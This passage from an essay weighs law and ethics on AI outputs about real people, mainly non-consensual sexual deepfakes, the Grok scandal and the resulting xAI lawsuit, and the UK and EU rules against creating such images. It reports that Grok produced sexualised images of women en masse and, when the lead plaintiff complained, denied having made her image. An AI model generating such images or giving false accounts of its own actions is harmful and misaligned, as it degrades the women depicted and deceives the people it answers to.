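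Answering on request avoids most false alarms, but it helps only people who know to ask. It also means keeping the files in the meantime, and they can leak. Deleting them removes that risk but also destroys the evidence the woman would need for a complaint.

| View | Write to everyone with a file | Answer on request | Delete without notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what affects experience can harm | Adds distress, so worth it only if people can act on the news | Mostly limits distress to people who chose to ask | Best for most people |
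| Frustrated desires harm | Good for those who want to know and bad for those who don't | Fits each person's wishes, if she knows she can ask | Ends the unwanted record but frustrates any wish to know |
| Some things are good or bad whatever people want | Good, if understanding one's own life is on the list | Leaves many people ignorant | Leaves everyone ignorant |
| People have an authority interest | Gives her the facts without asking whether she wants them | Best, if the company tells everyone that they can ask | The company decides for her a second time |

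Someone who accepts the experience requirement might still hesitate to endorse secret deletion as a general policy. If people learned that companies routinely deleted such files in secret, they would have reason to worry about every company, and that worry is a harm they would feel.

Answering on request is the best option on the desire and authority views if the company first asks all million users, in the same message, whether they want to see any guesses about their health. Because people without files also receive the message, it doesn't reveal who has one. This avoids the difficulty Ost and Gillespie found in asking victims, although the message can't reach people who have files but no account.

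The company could also report the files to a data-protection authority before deleting them. When data leak, the GDPR normally requires an organisation to tell the authority within 72 hours, but to tell the people affected only if the leak is likely to put them at high risk. Under a similar rule for secret profiles, an authority could investigate and fine the company without anyone telling a woman who would rather not know.

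## Rules on what may be generated about real people

A regulator can fine a company for keeping secret profiles even if the people profiled are never told. A rule that stops an output from being generated also protects people who would never find out about it, but what the rule should forbid depends on what is wrong with the output.

### What each theory implies

Someone who accepts the experience requirement has no objection to an image that stays secret forever, but has good reason to keep it secret. The natural rule would punish sharing, threats and careless storage, but not creation. Creation could still be banned as a precaution, much as speed limits forbid many journeys that would have hurt nobody. A ban would make sense if enough private images leak and it would prevent enough of those leaks.

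If frustrating people's desires harms them, a rule should follow what people want. Some people can't be asked, so the rule needs a default for each kind of output. Brigham and colleagues found strong opposition to making sexual deepfakes, which suggests forbidding sexual images unless the subject has agreed. A sensible rule might combine that with allowing ordinary mentions unless the subject has opted out. But politicians would presumably prefer not to be mocked, so the rule also has to consider other people's interests. Opt-outs also create a privacy problem. An image generator has to recognise a woman's face to honour her request that nobody generate it, so the company must keep biometric records of the people who opt out.

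If people have authority over their likeness, a creator needs consent before generating anything that falls under that authority, even if they keep the result private or label the picture as fake. Viewers of a labelled picture know that the woman didn't pose for it, but she still hasn't given permission. This rule needs a narrow account of what the authority covers, or the customer in Kirkpatrick's haircut example would need permission too. It also does little for the man in case B, who wants the chatbot to be accurate.

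Even a correct theory of wronging doesn't settle what the state should punish. On Owens's view, a father who loses touch with his adult children wrongs them, but nobody wants to prosecute him. Mill's harm principle would rule out an offence whose only purpose was to prevent harmless wrongs, while Ripstein's sovereignty principle would allow some such offences. In England and Wales, official proposals moved from a rule about sharing to one about consent in less than three years.

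### The Law Commission's advice against a making offence

The Law Commission is an independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales. In *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), it proposed making it a crime to take or share an intimate image of someone without consent, whatever the motive, or to threaten to share one. Sharing a deepfake would be treated like sharing a real photograph, but making a deepfake without sharing it would not be an offence. Some people the Commission consulted said making such images might be common and could cause similar harms, but it concluded that most of the harm arises when someone shares the image or threatens to.

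Allen (2022), in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse*, describes the reasoning in the full report. The Commission accepted that making a sexual deepfake violates the subject's sexual autonomy. But it thought that a subject who doesn't know about the image suffers little or no harm, so criminalising the making of it would interfere too much with the maker's freedom of expression. It treated secretly taking a real intimate photograph differently because it thought this invades privacy more tangibly and violates the victim's autonomy whether or not she knows.

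Allen finds this inconsistent, because the Commission also said that prosecutors should not have to prove harm. Allen argues that if the wrong lies in the act, then making the image is wrong too. I don't think this objection works. Legislators can ask whether a type of act usually does serious harm when they decide whether to make it a crime, and still not require proof of harm in each case. Drink-driving laws, for example, don't require proof that the driver hurt anyone.

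The comparison with secret photographs is a bigger problem for the Commission, because it also wanted to punish people who install hidden cameras, even when nobody can tell whether the camera took a picture. It considered the installation itself a violation, so it didn't accept that an intrusion must be felt to be worth punishing. It must have thought that a false image crosses a woman's boundaries less than a true one does, which is roughly Keren-Paz's view. That view concerns what she has authority over, and depends little on whether she knows about the picture.

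### McGlynn and Toparlak's case for an offence

In their expert opinion *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024), the law scholars Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak argue that creating such deepfakes should be an offence, and call the practice "the new voyeurism". Most legal systems punish voyeurs even if the victim never finds out and the voyeur never shares the recording. In their view, making a deepfake is a new and easier way of taking an intimate picture, because the man doesn't have to be near the woman.

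The comparison with voyeurism shows that a criminal offence need not depend on the victim's knowledge. It is weaker evidence that private deepfakes belong in the same category as hidden cameras, because a voyeur sees what the woman is really doing and the maker of a deepfake doesn't. McGlynn and Toparlak answer that the images feel real to victims. One said that looking at the original photographs, which she used to treasure, now felt like looking at "the picture of an assault". But she knew about the deepfakes, so her reaction can't show what is wrong with an image its subject never hears of.

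Two of their other arguments don't depend on any particular image. The first is that all women now live with the threat that someone will make such pictures of them. They cite a 2024 survey of women in which 91 percent thought deepfakes threatened women's safety. Like the fear of leaks, this is an objection to the practice more than to any single hidden image. But laws regulate practices, so the fear could still be a good reason for a law.

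The second argument is that a criminal law does more than punish people. It also makes clear to everyone that the conduct is wrong, and to search engines, payment companies and social networks that a site for making such images has no lawful purpose. McGlynn and Toparlak report that after the British government proposed an offence, the largest website for sexual deepfakes and a "nudify" app blocked visitors from the UK. The website did so before anyone could be prosecuted.

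They admit that the police will hear of an image only if it comes to light, for instance because its maker tells the victim or is hacked. They reply that many crimes are hard to enforce. This is fair, but it means that makers who keep their images secret will almost never be convicted, even though the offence would cover them.

In April 2024 the government proposed an offence that covered only people who made the images for sexual gratification or to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. McGlynn and Toparlak objected that motives are hard to prove and that defendants could claim they were joking or making art. One nudify app had already defended itself by saying its users appreciated the humour. According to Durham University's *Reforming Criminal Laws on Deepfakes and Image-based Sexual Abuse*, McGlynn then helped draft a version based on consent.

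### The offence in England and Wales

Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since 6 February 2026, makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another person without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The image must look like a photograph or film of the person and appear to show an adult in an intimate state, which broadly means naked or partly naked, doing something sexual, or using the toilet. Magistrates can impose up to six months in prison, a fine or both, and can take away the image and the device that holds it.

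The offence doesn't require sharing, harm, a particular motive or the victim's knowledge, so the man in case A commits it. The section doesn't mention AI, but it requires the picture to look like a photograph. It therefore excludes a nude in oils that anyone would recognise as a painting, but may cover a hand-painted scene that passes for a photograph. Moving an unaltered holiday snapshot into a folder of pornography isn't an offence because it creates no image, although Benn's account seems to condemn it.

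The Act is also less strict than Benn about consent, since general consent is enough if it covers the act in question.

A person charged with the offence has a defence if they prove they had a reasonable excuse. The Act doesn't define "reasonable excuse", and the government must publish a review of how the defence is working within two years of the offence taking effect.

Asking someone else to create such an image is a separate offence, whether or not the image is ever made and wherever in the world the other person is. If a man in Leeds asks a stranger abroad for a fake nude of his colleague and the stranger ignores him, he has broken the law even though nobody has used the colleague's face. A theory based on authority over one's likeness therefore has trouble explaining this offence, which makes more sense as prevention. It is less clear whether a man commits the offence by asking a chatbot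 that refuses, because the section refers to requests to persons.

The time limit for prosecuting someone who makes such an image suits a crime whose victim may never know about it. Prosecutors must start a case within six months of getting enough evidence, and never later than three years after the offence. The six months don't start when the victim finds out, whereas under many discovery rules in tort the time limit would. But if the police find a picture on a laptop that was made four years earlier, nobody can be convicted of making it. Dutch law avoids this gap by also punishing anyone who has such an image at their disposal. The Law Commission had advised against a possession offence, partly because people forget where their devices store copies.

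Davies-Jones (2026), the minister, wrote in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* that the government was bringing the offence into force because creating these images, "and the fear that they may be shared", could do profound and lasting harm to their targets. But the offence doesn't require the target to feel any harm. Parliament can consistently punish a whole class of acts because many of them frighten people, but the minister's reason doesn't explain why the man in case A deserves punishment, except as someone who broke a generally useful rule.

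### Grok and the lawsuit against xAI

Parliament had passed the Act in the summer of 2025, and critics accused the government of delaying the offence. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a scandal over Grok prompted the government to act. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. Users could publicly ask it to edit other people's photographs, and from late December 2025 huge numbers of them asked it to undress women.

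CyberScoop's *Undressed victims file class action lawsuit against xAI for Grok deepfakes* (2026) gives two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok generated. The New York Times counted 4.4 million images that Grok generated in nine days, and estimated that at least 1.8 million, or about 200,000 a day, were sexualised deepfakes of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated up to 3 million sexualised images of women, men and children.

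Women filed a class action against xAI in California on 23 January 2026. In *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, Hendrix (2026) recounts the allegations of the lead plaintiff, identified only as Jane Doe. She says she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. The image stayed up for three days, more than a hundred people saw it, and X refused to remove it. When she complained to Grok, it denied having made the image and apologised for what was happening to her. She panicked that her employer or colleagues would think the picture was real.

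Doe suffered harm on any theory. But there were at least 1.8 million images in nine days, so many of the women pictured have probably never found out. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *TransUnion*, a woman whose image Grok posted on X looks like one of the 1,853 people whose files TransUnion sent out, because others could see the image. Researchers also found that they could make more graphic images on Grok's own website. A woman whose picture exists only in one user's account there looks more like one of the 6,332 whose files TransUnion never sent out. The same model could make equally degrading pictures of both women, but a federal court might hear only the first woman's case.

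Doe's lawyers make eleven claims, including negligence, defamation and invasion of privacy. They also allege that xAI left out industry-standard safeguards. When criticism grew, xAI limited the feature on X to paying subscribers, which the plaintiffs describe as a further attempt to profit from it. On the day the plaintiffs sued, 35 state attorneys general wrote to Musk to demand changes, and the European Union opened formal proceedings three days later.

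The US Senate had also just passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would give people a federal right to sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. The 2024 version that McGlynn and Toparlak describe covers someone who produces or possesses a deepfake only if he intends to disclose it. Under that wording, the woman in case A would have no claim even if she found out.

### Banning the tool

A law against creating certain images of real people works only after somebody discovers what a creator did. A rule that stops an AI tool from generating those images can also protect a woman who would never have known to complain.

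In the UK, section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, also makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply something for use as a generator of purported intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person would think it was for that purpose. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, six times the maximum for creating such an image. Company directors can be guilty if they agreed to the offence or knowingly let it happen. A supplier has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to stop people from making such images without consent.

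The European Union added a ban to its AI Act that has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. The consent must be explicit, informed and specific to "that generation or manipulation" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). This is much closer to Benn's standard than British law is. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

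The European Parliament's *AI Act* explains that, under the EU ban on AI nudification apps, companies may still offer general image generators that someone could trick into making a nude if the systems have adequate technical safeguards. Read literally, the ban's wording would cover all such generators. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

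Euronews (2026) reported that the ban also targets users who create such images, but it probably covers only some of them. The AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so the man in case A probably doesn't break it, though the company that sold him the tool might.

| Rule or proposal | What it forbids | Does the man in case A break it? |
|---|---|---|
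| Law Commission, 2022 | Sharing a fake intimate image without consent, or threatening to | No |
| British government proposal, April 2024 | Creating one for sexual gratification or to distress | Yes |
| DEFIANCE Act, as introduced in 2024 | Disclosing one, or making one with the intention of disclosing it | No |
| England and Wales, since February 2026 | Creating or requesting one without consent | Yes |
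| UK, since June 2026 | Making or supplying a tool for creating them | No, but his supplier may |
| EU, since December 2026 | Offering a system that creates them without adequate safeguards, or using one professionally | Probably not, but his supplier may |

It is too early to say how well the EU ban works. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' apps but still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible the day after the ban took effect. Regulators will have even more trouble controlling free software that people have already downloaded.

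### The developers' own rules

Developers also publish rules for their users, which cover far more than sexual images. They revise these rules often, so the versions compared here are those in force at the end of 2025.

Anthropic and Google banned pornographic material whether or not the subject consented, while OpenAI banned intimate content made without consent. xAI's rules for users forbade depicting real people in a pornographic manner. But Doe's lawyers quote instructions xAI had published for Grok, which placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" outside a separate policy. The large number of images in January suggests that the instructions to the model mattered more than the rules for users.

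OpenAI prohibited using its services for defamation, and Anthropic prohibited creating misleading information about a person. Rules like these bind the user, who did nothing wrong in case B. They don't help when a model invents an accusation by itself, because that depends on how the developer trains and tests the model.

The rules on private facts come closer to protecting people who never find out. OpenAI barred users from profiling people without their authorisation and from using its models to infer people's sensitive characteristics. If the company in case C had used an OpenAI model, it would probably have broken that rule as soon as the model guessed at the woman's illness, whether or not anyone opened the file. Google's rules required consent only where local law did.

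The rules on imitation were different because they mostly depended on whether it deceived people. OpenAI required consent for a realistic image or voice when people could mistake it for the real thing, and Google forbade impersonating someone to deceive. The managers in case D know they are questioning a simulation, so they would have broken neither rule. Someone who thinks the employee has authority over imitations of herself will find these rules too weak.

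OpenAI's video app Sora used a stricter system when it launched in autumn 2025. A user could record her face and voice, decide who could put her in videos, and withdraw permission later. She could also see every video that included her, even drafts that their makers had never posted, which is the reverse of a sealed case. The system fits the authority view very well, but it works only inside one company's app, and the subject has to give the company her biometric data to be protected.

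### What the rules cost

A consent rule that covers only realistic intimate images restricts satire and biography little. A cartoonist can still draw a minister naked, and a biographer can still describe an affair. A rule that covered every likeness or every statement would restrict them much more, because hardly any politician would license mockery and few people would approve a chapter about their worst behaviour. For non-sexual material, a rule against deception seems better, since it allows labelled satire. But the case for that rule has to rest on the value of satire and history to other people, because on the authority view, labelling a satirical video of the minister gives him no more say over it.

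McGlynn and Toparlak oppose any artistic exception for sexual deepfakes. They think prosecutors would find an artistic defence very hard to refute, and that a sexual deepfake presented as art still lacks the subject's consent. The British defence of reasonable excuse leaves the courts to decide whether art counts. A satirist who makes a photorealistic nude of a head of government won't know in advance whether the defence applies, so some satirists will give up the idea.

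Such rules can complicate research, because finding out whether an image generator will undress people requires trying it, as the researchers who tested Grok did. The UK offence of supplying generators has defences for the security services, for the regulator Ofcom and for work to prevent or detect crime, but none specifically for academics or a company's own testers. Testers can mostly avoid the problem by using pictures of themselves or of volunteers. McGlynn and Toparlak note that existing detectors work better on deepfakes of men than of women. Correcting this presumably takes more fake images of women, which could be made from pictures of consenting adults.

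Keren-Paz's worry about private fantasy applies to these laws with some force. But the British offence doesn't cover most fantasy, including daydreams, drawings and writing, so a man may ask a chatbot for an explicit story about his colleague and keep it without breaking section 138. He does lose the realistic picture. Whether that is a serious loss depends on whether he was entitled to it, which is the question about case A again. At most, the narrowness of the offence makes the law less oppressive than a general ban on sexual fictions about real people.

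Surveillance may be the most serious drawback of banning sexual images made without consent. A generator can't tell from a photograph whether the woman in it has consented. The company can refuse every sexual image of a real person, which also stops couples from making pictures of themselves, or it can check her identity and consent, which means collecting more data about her. It can also scan users' requests. The UK government said it would make creating sexual images without consent a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, so that platforms have to take proactive steps against them.

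Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service gets ten million image requests a day and that 1,000 of them are for sexual images without consent. A filter catches 950 of these and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest, which is about 50,000 requests. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged requests are then for such images. If the generator only refuses flagged requests, the harm is mild, since some people can't edit their beach photographs. If an employee looks at each one, strangers will see tens of thousands of innocent private pictures every day.

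Review by employees can also make things worse for the subject. If the man in case A had used such a service and a reviewer had opened the picture he made, someone else would have seen it and a log would connect her face with it, so the case would no longer be sealed. Refusing before generation is therefore better for her, on every theory, than detecting the picture afterwards. If the service refuses, there is no picture to leak, no image that goes against her wishes and no use of her face without permission. The service also doesn't need to keep a record of who asked.

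Refusal doesn't work when the man runs a downloaded model on his own computer and removes its safeguards. The police could catch him before the picture was discovered only by searching computers like his or requiring software that inspects them. Most of the people they inspected would have done nothing wrong, and if the inspection were secret, they too would be the subjects of files they didn't know about.
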